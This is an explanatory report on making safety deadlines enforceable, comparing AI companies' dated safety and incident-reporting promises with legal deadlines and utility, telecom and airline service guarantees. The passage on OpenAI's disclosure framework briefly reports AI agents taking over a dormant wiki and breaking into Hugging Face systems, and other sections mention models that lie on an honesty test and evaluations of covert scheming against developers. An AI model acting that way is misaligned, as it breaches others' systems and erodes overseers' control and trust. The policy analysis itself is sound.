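# Enforceable deadlines for AI safety evaluations and incident response

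## What makes a promise with a deadline enforceable?

A deadline is enforceable when a party must do a defined thing by a fixed time and faces a consequence for lateness that it cannot waive. Such deadlines are common outside technology. For example, some utilities must pay customers a set sum when a repair runs late, which is known as a service guarantee.

A company that builds advanced AI models can promise to test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards (safety evaluations) by a certain date. It can also promise a deadline for reporting events in which an AI system has caused harm or come close to it (incidents), which other people need to hear about quickly. These promises are harder to enforce than a utility's because they protect the general public, most of whom have no dealings with the company over the matter, and because the company making them is a private firm.

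Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* reprints influential definitions from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law. The Restatement defines a promise as a show of intention to act in a specified way that justifies someone else in thinking a commitment exists. A contract is a promise for whose breach the law gives a remedy, or whose performance the law recognises as a duty. Many promises don't meet that definition. Another section, reproduced in Davis's *Contracts in United States Common Law*, requires the terms to give a basis for telling whether a breach has happened and for choosing a remedy. A promise to leave someone "a share" of a fortune fails this test because almost anything the promisor did would count as keeping it. The treatise chapter *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option* lists it among promises that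 are "illusory and unenforceable".

### The parts of a dated promise

A promise with a deadline needs eight parts to be binding. It needs an obligor, the party that owes the act, and a beneficiary, whoever the act protects, whether or not the promise was addressed to them. It also needs a defined act, a trigger that starts the clock, a time limit, someone who can verify performance, a consequence for missing the limit, and someone who can demand that consequence.

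A pizza delivery promise has all eight parts. The American chain Domino's guaranteed delivery within 30 minutes from 1984 until December 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery Pledge*. Deseret News' *Domino's Puts the Brakes on 30-Minute Deliveries* (1993) gives the penalty for a late delivery as $3 off. The table fills in the parts missing from the slogan by common sense, then removes the parts one at a time.

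| Part | In the pizza guarantee | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligor | The store that takes the order | The store blames the chain, and the chain blames the store |
| Beneficiary | The customer who ordered | The store picks which late customers to compensate |
| Defined act | The right pizza, at the door | The store counts a pizza leaving the oven as delivery |
| Trigger | The customer places the order | The store starts the clock once a driver is free |
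| Time limit | 30 minutes | "Fast" means whatever the store managed that night |
| Verifier | The customer, with a watch | The store certifies its own punctuality |
| Consequence | $3 off | Lateness costs the store an apology, if it offers one |
| Someone able to demand it | The customer, who has not yet paid | The store decides whether to hand over the $3 |

In every row of the last column, the decision goes back to the seller. The guarantee was also unusually easy to enforce, because the same person benefited from it, checked whether it was kept, made the claim and held the money. When a promise protects the public, different people hold these roles. Residents of a city cannot see whether an AI company has tested its model, so somebody else has to check, and perhaps a third party has to sue.

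### Where discretion remains

Under discretionary delivery, the party that owes a duty, or an official, decides case by case whether and when to perform or pay. This discretion is easy to miss because a text can contain a date and the word "shall" and still let someone decide whether the duty applies, when the clock starts, and whether to punish a breach. American law on slow government agencies has examples of each, since Congress often sets deadlines for agencies and agencies often miss them.

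A single verb can determine whether the duty applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), a legal guide written for Congress, describes a suit over river herring that failed because the statute said the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a fishery plan. Even "shall" is not always enough. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, the Department of the Interior began a review of its environmental procedures in October 2011, then took no further action. More than six years later, a court held that it could not order the department to finish, because the law required it to "continue to review" its procedures but not to complete a review. A company's pledge to keep evaluating its models would likewise not oblige it to complete an evaluation.

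Enforceability also depends on who controls when a deadline starts and whether it can be extended. Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has one year to finalize the protected habitat of a threatened animal, but the year starts when the Service itself publishes a proposed rule. The Service can also add a year by finding that the habitat cannot yet be determined. It did this for the Rio Grande silvery minnow, which by then occupied only 5% of its historic range, and announced the extension in July 1994, more than four months after the original deadline had passed.

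The government also missed the extended deadline of March 1, 1995, and two environmental groups sued in 1997. It admitted the breach but said it lacked the money, because Congress had frozen the relevant spending for 13 months and the Service had a backlog of 243 proposed listings when the freeze ended. The trial judge accepted this and put the case on hold until October 1999, but the Tenth Circuit (1998), a federal appeals court, reversed. Under the governing statute, courts "shall" compel action that an agency unlawfully withholds, and the Tenth Circuit concluded that they therefore could not excuse a missed deadline for lack of money. Courts in Washington, D.C. read the same statute differently. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which had repeatedly missed a 180-day limit on generic drug applications. The judges declined to order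 it to act because moving one applicant to the front of the queue would only push the others back. Whether a missed deadline has a consequence can therefore depend on where the claimant sues.

A deadline with no consequence attached has a modest effect. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites an official count in which the Environmental Protection Agency missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act, and a study in which agencies finished on average 386 days late. The Congressional Research Service reports that, other things being equal, agencies under a deadline move a few months faster than agencies without one. It describes stronger results from hammer provisions, which set a consequence that takes effect automatically when the date is missed, so nobody has to sue and no judge has to weigh the agency's excuses. A 1984 law provided that certain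 methods of waste disposal would become illegal if the regulations for them did not arrive on time. A 1990 law provided that draft rules on food labels would become final if the agency ran late.

### Why anyone would bind themselves

Enforcement can also benefit the party that makes the promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right lets a corporation make promises that others can rely on. For example, a firm that could not be sued would struggle to get a loan, because the lender would have only the firm's word that it would repay.

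In an example from Schelling's essay, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the true figure and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so a seller who sees the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling notes that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore holds only if whoever can release it refuses to do so, which matters for any penalty that a regulator may waive.

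According to the essay, a credible threat should also leave as little as possible to judgment, because when the limits are vague, both sides will prefer to ignore a violation. The terms have to depend on something people can observe, even when that is not what they care about. For example, a firm pays a salesman for sales because it cannot measure effort. Where performance is a matter of degree, somebody has to draw an arbitrary line, such as a thirty-minute limit on pizza delivery, so that no one needs to argue about whether the pizza was late.

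Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, which is more surprising because it doesn't assume bad faith. Suppose a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would pay for dams if the houses were already there. It announces that it will build no dams. People can see that it will build them once they have moved in, so they build houses, and the government then pays for the dams. The government did what was best in the circumstances at each step, but ended up with the outcome it least wanted. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

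The algebra is short. Let S be the welfare of society, x₁ and x₂ what people do in two successive periods, and π₁ and π₂ the government's policy in each. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy. In the second period a government with a free hand picks π₂ and treats x₁ as settled, since the houses are standing. The best plan made in advance would also count the effect of the expected π₂ on x₁. The free hand leaves out this term:

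(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how strongly people's early choices respond to the policy they expect later. The term in brackets is how much those choices matter, both directly and through their effect on what people do next. Discretion does no harm only if one of the two is zero.

An AI company that promises to finish its safety tests before a release earns trust from customers and legislators when it announces the promise. By launch day it already has that trust, a rival may be about to ship, and another two weeks of testing looks expensive. Each decision to go ahead can be defensible on its own, and outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start. A company that means what it says therefore gains from being unable to back out, but only if somebody rewards the commitment. Otherwise, the company has to be bound from outside by a contract,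 a licence or a statute.

### The case for discretion

Deadlines are set before anyone knows what will happen, and the body setting them usually knows less about how long the work will take than the body doing it. After the financial crisis, Congress required regulators to write more than 400 rules within one year under the Dodd-Frank Act. Wu notes that 224 of them existed in any form by May 2023, and that the agencies and some legislators blamed the deadlines. Heavier penalties can make a bad deadline worse. A case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that hammer provisions did get rules out quickly, but that the agency neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific questions.

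Fixed dates can also reward haste. Domino's dropped its delivery-time guarantee days after a jury awarded nearly $79 million to a St. Louis woman whose car was hit by a delivery driver who ran a red light. Earlier that year, the company had agreed to pay $2.8 million to the family of an Indiana woman killed in a collision with a driver accused of speeding to meet the guarantee. Its president told the Los Angeles Times that Domino's was "the safest delivery company in the world", and a verdict about one crash does not show how its accident rate compared with those of other companies. Still, the worry is sound in principle, because the guarantee penalized lateness, which customers could measure, but not careless driving, which they could not see.

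The minnow case shows the drawback of rigid deadlines most clearly. The Fish and Wildlife Service had ranked its backlog and put habitat decisions last because it believed they added little protection for species already on the endangered list. The Tenth Circuit disagreed about their value, but it ruled against the agency for missing the deadline, regardless of that disagreement. The agency may have been right about where its money would save the most animals.

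Much of this is an argument against badly chosen dates and missing exceptions, and less against taking the decision away from the obligor once the date has passed. A rule can include exceptions if they are written beforehand and limited. The Endangered Species Act, for example, allowed a single one-year extension on a stated finding. Kydland and Prescott make a related point about patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to cancel the patent and let everyone use it, but hardly anyone proposes deciding patent policy that way. The debate is about how long patents should last. A fixed rule will still sometimes give the wrong answer in cases nobody foresaw, but it is worth accepting those errors when the obligor has a standing reason to find every case exceptional, as a company with a product to launch does.

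### Safety evaluations and AI incidents

A safety evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, illustrates the range of methods with the example of a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only ordinary reference material, then compare how many succeeded. No one can run that experiment safely. Researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless substitute, which is expensive and slow, or they can ask the model a list of biology questions, which is quick and was the usual method when the primer appeared. The results are most useful before the company decides whether to release the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system,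 anyone with a copy can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or escapes the control of the people running it. Most definitions would include the theft of model weights, or an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers during a routine task. Speed matters because the harm may still be going on. The affected organisation cannot fix the vulnerability or warn its users until it knows about the incident, and other companies may be running the same model with the same fault.

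It is easy to check whether an incident report met its deadline, because a document reaches a named office at a recorded time. The first version can be brief and leave the causes for later. People can still dispute what triggered the deadline, including whether the event was serious enough to report and when the company knew of it. An evaluation can have a trigger as plain as a planned release, but it is hard to know when the work is done. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that a model which seems to lack an ability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with better tools, so a negative result is never quite final. A positive result can also mislead if the model had memorised similar problems. A company that owed "an evaluation by Friday" could ask its model fifty questions on Thursday afternoon and meet the deadline. To prevent that, the duty would need some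 of Schelling's arbitrary lines, such as a named set of tests, a minimum effort to draw out the ability, and a written result that goes to someone outside the company.

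## What have AI companies promised to do by a date, and did they do it?

AI companies have kept some of their dated safety promises, missed others, and met several only on a generous reading. All of these promises were voluntary. Outside researchers and journalists did most of the checking on their own initiative, and a company that missed a date risked little more than bad publicity. Companies made the newest promises between September and December 2026, and most of those deadlines had not passed as of 5 December.

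### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would do safety research, reward outsiders who reported flaws in their systems (bug bounties), and attack their own models to find weaknesses before releasing them (red-teaming). The release of a model set a clear deadline for red-teaming it, but each company decided how much testing was enough.

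A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported patchy compliance. Its main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who compared the wording of the promises with what the companies visibly did. His method identifies gaps rather than giving a score, and it depends on what companies choose to publish. Stein-Perlman thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the commitments explicitly mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

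The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of the model GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI could still say it had tested the model before release, as it had promised.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. That leaves eight of the twenty without one, ten months after the original deadline.

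METR also checked the twelve documents for nine common elements. The check covers only what the companies wrote, not whether they did it. All twelve documents describe how the company may update its policy. Nine specify when or how often the company will run evaluations, eight include conditions for halting the development of a model, and seven commit the company to tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities.

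xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the February 2025 deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months late, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies and wants stricter rules. Nobody had the power to penalize xAI for the delay, or even to rule on whether the placeholders counted.

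### When a framework stood in the way of a release

The frameworks also created deadlines tied to events, since a company that promises a test or safeguard before a release has to finish it by launch day. The August version of xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, as Gallagher recounts, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. The 50% threshold was the kind of arbitrary but observable line that Schelling recommended, but it failed because xAI could decide which models it covered.

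Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the launch it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing the model and its test results. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but contradicts Google's account. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven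 days before its documentation appeared.

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its safety policy required. The policy, called the Preparedness Framework, requires extra protections once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated High for hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that the protections against the model acting deceptively might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant those protections only for models that could also work alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI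 had put the same protections in place, this time for models it used heavily inside the company.

The critics may be right about all three companies, but nobody had the authority to rule on their objections before the companies released the models. Customers were already using the models by the time outsiders had read the documents.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

In September 2026, OpenAI set itself deadlines for telling the public about misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from the intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Among AI companies' voluntary commitments, this is the closest to a service guarantee because it has a published standard and deadlines counted in days, but it sets no fixed consequence for missing them.

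Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's AI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring and chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI then promised a disclosure framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It kept that promise on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six cases.

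Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describe the procedure:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. Safety and alignment teams look into what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to tell the public.
3. They put the case on one of three tracks: ready for disclosure, minor investigation or larger investigation.
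4. OpenAI publishes a ready case within six business days and a minor investigation within twelve. A larger investigation has no fixed date.
5. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, but has been overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

Suppose staff sort a case on Monday 19 October and the deadline is counted from that day. The report is due by 27 October if the case is ready, or by 4 November if it needs a minor investigation. If it needs a larger investigation, the report has no deadline.

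The first discretionary step comes before any deadline starts to run. An employee "may" flag a case but has no duty to, and outsiders have no equivalent right. The criteria are broad. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* explains that a case need not have caused harm or belong to a pattern. This is an improvement on the wiki episode, which OpenAI had kept quiet on the grounds that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Not being a security incident would no longer be enough to rule a case out. But ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that technical staff still decide whether a flagged case becomes public.

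The choice of track matters even more, because it sets the deadline. The teams that would have to meet a six-day limit can double it by deciding that a case needs a minor investigation, or remove it by deciding that the case needs a larger one. They could do this without acting in bad faith, because a careful investigator can usually think of something else to check, and the framework doesn't penalize extra checking.

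The worst cases will also tend to go on the track that has no deadline. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said its most serious incident so far, in which its models broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, would have counted as a larger investigation. OpenAI has a good reason to treat such cases differently, because publishing the details before the other organisation has fixed the weakness could invite more attacks. That justifies delaying the details, but a short notice that something has happened usually gives an attacker little to work with. OpenAI says it "may" issue such a notice before an investigation ends. Changing "may" to "will" and adding a number of days would close most of the gap left by the missing deadline.

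Even the tracks with deadlines allow some delay. Gulf News describes the six and twelve days as limits OpenAI "aims to" meet, and Fried and Sabin report that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. The framework sets no penalty for a late report, and an employee's appeal goes to higher levels of the same company that made the decision. To check whether OpenAI met its deadlines, an outsider would need to know when an employee flagged each case and when staff assigned it to a track.

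Still, OpenAI used to disclose cases much more slowly. The oldest of the six cases it published in September 2026 dated from October 2025. The company admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to collect several cases in one report. Six business days would be a large change if OpenAI keeps to it, and the published number gives critics a definite standard to cite if it doesn't.

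### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee it all.

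The AI Accord signed by Trump and industry leaders has no dates. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, including its closing statement that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not any law requires it. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start". Days later Trump created a federal task force on AI, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge.

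The dates came on 3 December, after members of the task force met the companies. The table combines an account of the White House statement published by the broadcaster CNA with a fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

| Milestone | Date | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to |
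| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to |
| Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Committed to |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | Will aim to |

Because the companies "committed to" standards, any company without them on 1 February 2027 will have broken its word. The wording for the board committee is only "will aim to", so a company whose committee first meets in April can say that it aimed for January, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. The White House used this weaker phrase for the only milestone that involves reviewing compliance with the whole Accord.

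The firmer promises are loose in other ways. The companies committed to having minimum "internal" standards, but the published wording doesn't specify how demanding those standards must be, so a short memo might qualify. The roadmap is a promise to announce a timeline, so the controls have no deadline until each company picks one. Under the Accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and have no stated duty to report to the government or the public. The published milestones include no consequences for missing them.

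None of the four dates had arrived by 5 December, so no company could yet have missed one. OpenAI had already taken a step towards the auditor milestone by signing agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. It presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord, a claim the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would catch them.

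The agreements look worse when compared with an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 12 September he promised to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, can speak only to some of the staff, and will stay for short, fixed periods. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord and left out Altman's pledge. If no one else tracks a company's overlapping promises, the company can choose which one to be measured against. OpenAI will also decide whether short assessments with an agreed scope count as hiring "an external auditor to monitor model safety".

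### Anthropic's promises to wait

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had the strictest promise of any leading AI company. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model gained a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic would put a matching safeguard in place or pause. In February 2026 it released a third version of the policy that no longer included the commitment to pause. Gallagher treats this as the most important case in the record because Anthropic got out of its promise without having to breach it. It did so by rewriting the policy, which all twelve companies in METR's survey allow themselves to do.

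The company made new promises nine months later, this time with numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI more powerful.

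A promise to wait is easier to define than a promise to test, because the company only has to refrain from something until a certain day. But verifying it is harder, because training runs start inside a company's own computing clusters. Outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic, a leak or an embedded evaluator to learn that one had begun early. Anthropic can also influence when the 14-day wait starts, because it decides when a model counts as new and finished. Someone must also distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which often use the same experiments.

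Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment, so Anthropic can end it without breaking its word. The pretraining delay was only five days old on 5 December. Breaking either promise carries no penalty, and there is no sign yet that Anthropic has done so.

### Why companies keep room to move

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defends flexibility. According to Gallagher, he said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The people running the tests knew that if a model crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

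A deadline with an automatic penalty would have the same problem. A company that must pay for each late incident report has a reason to decide that an event was not an incident, just as a company that must pause has a reason to find its model harmless. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a serious objection to strict consequences when the company judges its own performance. It is much weaker when someone else does the judging, so it supports outside verification at least as much as it supports flexibility.

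Competition is the more familiar reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, arguing that investors would not fund expensive training runs at a firm that holds itself back. Altman has rejected this reasoning, at least in public. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes him criticizing companies that promise to be responsible only if others are: "There should be no qualifier on that." Kaplan's point carries some weight against promises that one company makes alone, but less against the Accord's milestones, because they give six rivals the same dates.

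Companies and their defenders also argue that nobody knows enough yet to settle the details. OpenAI calls its reporting framework "a work in progress" and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were quicker and more adaptable than legislation and let lawmakers see how a policy works before writing it into law. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the technology changes too fast for officials to set the best technical standards, and Gallagher, who favours stricter rules, thinks he is probably right about that.

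Because of this uncertainty, companies can reasonably keep revising what an evaluation should contain or which behaviour they should report, but it is a poor excuse for missing a deadline once a company has settled what it will do and by when. xAI's framework was six months late, even though writing a policy did not depend on solving any open problem in measuring AI.

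## How do statutory service guarantees work?

None of the AI companies' promises with deadlines included a payment for lateness. Under a statutory service guarantee, a legislature, or a regulator it has authorized, sets both the deadline and the consequence of missing it, usually a payment.

Britain introduced statutory service guarantees for its privatised utilities in the early 1990s, the European Union adopted a set for air passengers in 2004, and Indian states began applying them to their own officials in 2010. They differ most in how much the person who waited must do to enforce them. An applicant in India may have to go through two appeals, and an air passenger has to file a claim. A British broadband customer can get a credit on the next bill just by reporting a fault.

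### India: a penalty on the official

Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, passed the country's first law of this kind. The stated purpose of the Madhya Pradesh Legislature's *Madhya Pradesh Lok Sewaon Ke Pradan Ki Guarantee Vidheyak, 2010* (2010), roughly "guarantee of the delivery of public services", is to deliver them "within the stipulated time limit". Many other states have since passed similar laws.

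The Act covers only the services that the state government lists in an official notice, called a notification. The notification names the service, the time limit, the "designated officer" who must provide it, and the more senior officials who will hear appeals. Typical services are certificates that people need in order to get something else, such as proof of residence. The government therefore decides which of its own services are guaranteed.

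Suppose the notified limit for a residence certificate is 15 days. A late application would go through these steps:

1. The applicant hands in a complete application and gets a receipt, which starts the clock.
2. By day 15 the designated officer must issue the certificate or refuse it in writing, with reasons.
3. If the officer does neither, the applicant has 30 days to appeal to the first appeal officer, who can order the designated officer to act by a new date.
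4. If that fails, the applicant has another 60 days to go to a second appellate authority, which can order delivery and also penalise the officer.

The penalty for delay is 250 rupees a day, up to 5,000 rupees. A certificate that came ten days late could cost the officer 2,500 rupees, and the penalty stops growing after 20 days. An officer who never provides the service faces a lump-sum penalty of between 500 and 5,000 rupees. The second authority may award the applicant compensation out of the penalty, up to its full amount.

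Compensation for late service is still mostly discretionary. The second authority must hear the officer first and can impose a penalty only if it finds that the officer had no "sufficient and reasonable cause" for the delay. It then decides whether to give the applicant any of the money. An applicant who obtains the certificate after the first appeal also has little reason to file a second for a possible share of 5,000 rupees.

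The Act is more effective as a way of getting the certificate. Either appeal can end in an order to deliver it, which most applicants will value more than the compensation. A named officer also has to answer for the delay, but that officer may not be at fault. If an office is late because its department left half the posts empty, the officer still pays the fine unless the authority accepts the shortage as a reasonable cause.

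Applicants can get money more easily under Delhi's 2011 law because they don't need to win an appeal first. The payment is tiny, at 10 rupees for each day of delay up to 200 rupees, and the applicant can ask for it when collecting the late document. A separate officer pays it and recovers the sum from the official responsible.

### Britain: payments from private energy companies

John Major's government launched the Citizen's Charter in 1991, promising published standards for public services and redress when services fell short. Because the government had already sold the gas and electricity industries, it could not simply instruct their staff to be punctual. The Competition and Service (Utilities) Act 1992 strengthened utility regulators' powers to set standards for how individual customers were treated, with a fixed payment for each failure.

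Ofgem, the energy regulator, now sets these guaranteed standards. They bind suppliers, which sell energy, and distributors, which run the local wires.

Under one of the newest standards, in force since February 2026, a household that waits more than six weeks for a smart meter installation appointment automatically receives £40, according to Laleye (2026), in *British Gas, Octopus, EDF and OVO customers in line for £40 boost*. The supplier owes the same sum if an appointment fails because of a fault within its control. If a household asks for a meter on 1 September 2026, its six weeks run out on 13 October. The supplier already has the date of the request, the date of any appointment and the household's account, so it can work out whether it owes £40 without anyone contacting it.

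The suppliers' standards also require a supplier to pay compensation within ten working days, and to pay a second £40 if the first is late. Without that rule, a supplier could pay a year later and still meet its guarantee of prompt service.

Distributors find it harder to know when they have failed. *The Guaranteed Standards of Performance Customer Payment Scheme* (2026), a guide from the distributor National Grid, explains that companies make most payments automatically, but that customers have to claim where the company may not know about the failure. For example, a distributor may not notice a fault on the line to a single house until somebody rings.

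The distributors' payments also keep their value without a new decision each year, because Ofgem amended the regulations in July 2023 to link the amounts to consumer prices through a formula (Ofgem, 2026). Ofgem's *Adjustments to the Guaranteed Standards of Performance* (2026) applied the formula for the year and required distributors to put the new amounts in place by 1 April.

### Telecoms: a scheme that companies choose to join

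Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, achieved a similar result without forcing providers to take part. In 2017 it was preparing to impose compensation rules on broadband and landline providers, but held off when several of the largest offered their own code. The scheme started in April 2019, and Ofcom's *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020) describes it as voluntary. Ten providers now belong, including BT, Sky, Virgin Media and Vodafone.

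According to Ofcom (2026), customers currently get £10.34 for each calendar day that a service stays broken after the provider has had two full working days to fix it fully. They get £32.31 if the provider misses an appointment or cancels it with less than 24 hours' notice, and £6.46 for each day that a new service starts late.

Suppose a customer reports a dead broadband line on a Monday. The provider has two full working days, Tuesday and Wednesday, to fix it. If the line is still dead on Thursday, the daily payments begin, and by the end of Sunday they total £41.36 for four days. If an engineer also missed an appointment on Friday, the total is £73.67. Weekend days count towards the payments, but not towards the provider's two working days. The provider has 30 days from restoring the service to credit the customer's account, according to the Communications Ombudsman's *Automatic broadband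 compensation*.

Even with automatic compensation, the customer sometimes has to report the problem. Under the *Industry code of practice for automatic compensation* (2024), a customer whose broadband router has not arrived by the activation date must tell the provider, because the provider has no other way of knowing. The provider then owes nothing if it can show proof of postage.

The obvious weakness of a voluntary scheme is incomplete coverage. Customers of providers outside the scheme have no such guarantee, and restrictions apply to TalkTalk customers who are not on Openreach, the largest national network. A member might also leave. But a provider that has joined no longer decides whether each late repair deserves a payment, so it has much less discretion than AI companies kept for themselves in 2023 and 2024. Joining was also not entirely voluntary, because a regulator was ready to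 act if providers did not sign up.

### Air travel: compensation for those who ask

Under a 2004 EU regulation, airlines owe passengers a fixed sum for cancelling a flight at short notice, refusing them boarding or arriving at least three hours late. The sum is €250 for journeys of up to 1,500 kilometres, €400 for longer journeys within the EU and for other journeys of up to 3,500 kilometres, and €600 for the rest. Airlines can halve the €600 if the passenger arrives no more than four hours late. The 2004 text did not expressly provide compensation for delays, but in 2009 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it as requiring such compensation.

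Lawmakers finished a long-running reform of these rules in 2026. The European Commission had proposed raising the thresholds for delay, but Parliament and the Council agreed in June to keep the three-hour threshold (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament approved the text in July by 646 votes to 12 (European Parliament, *Air passenger rights*, 2026). The new regulation entered into force on 22 October 2026, but most of it will apply only from 23 October 2027, according to Mondaq's *Evolution Delivered* (2026), an analysis for airlines. Until then, passengers claim under the old text, which has the same three sums but lacks the new deadlines for airlines to reply.

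For example, a passenger flies from Madrid to Warsaw on 1 December 2027, after the new rules start to apply. The ticket gives an arrival time of 14:00, but the aircraft reaches its stand at 17:20. The steps below follow the Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Regulation (EC)* (2026).

1. The passenger is 3 hours and 20 minutes late on a journey of more than 1,500 kilometres within the EU, so the sum is €400.
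2. The airline has 96 hours, until the evening of 5 December, to send the passenger an electronic notice of the right to compensation and instructions for claiming it.
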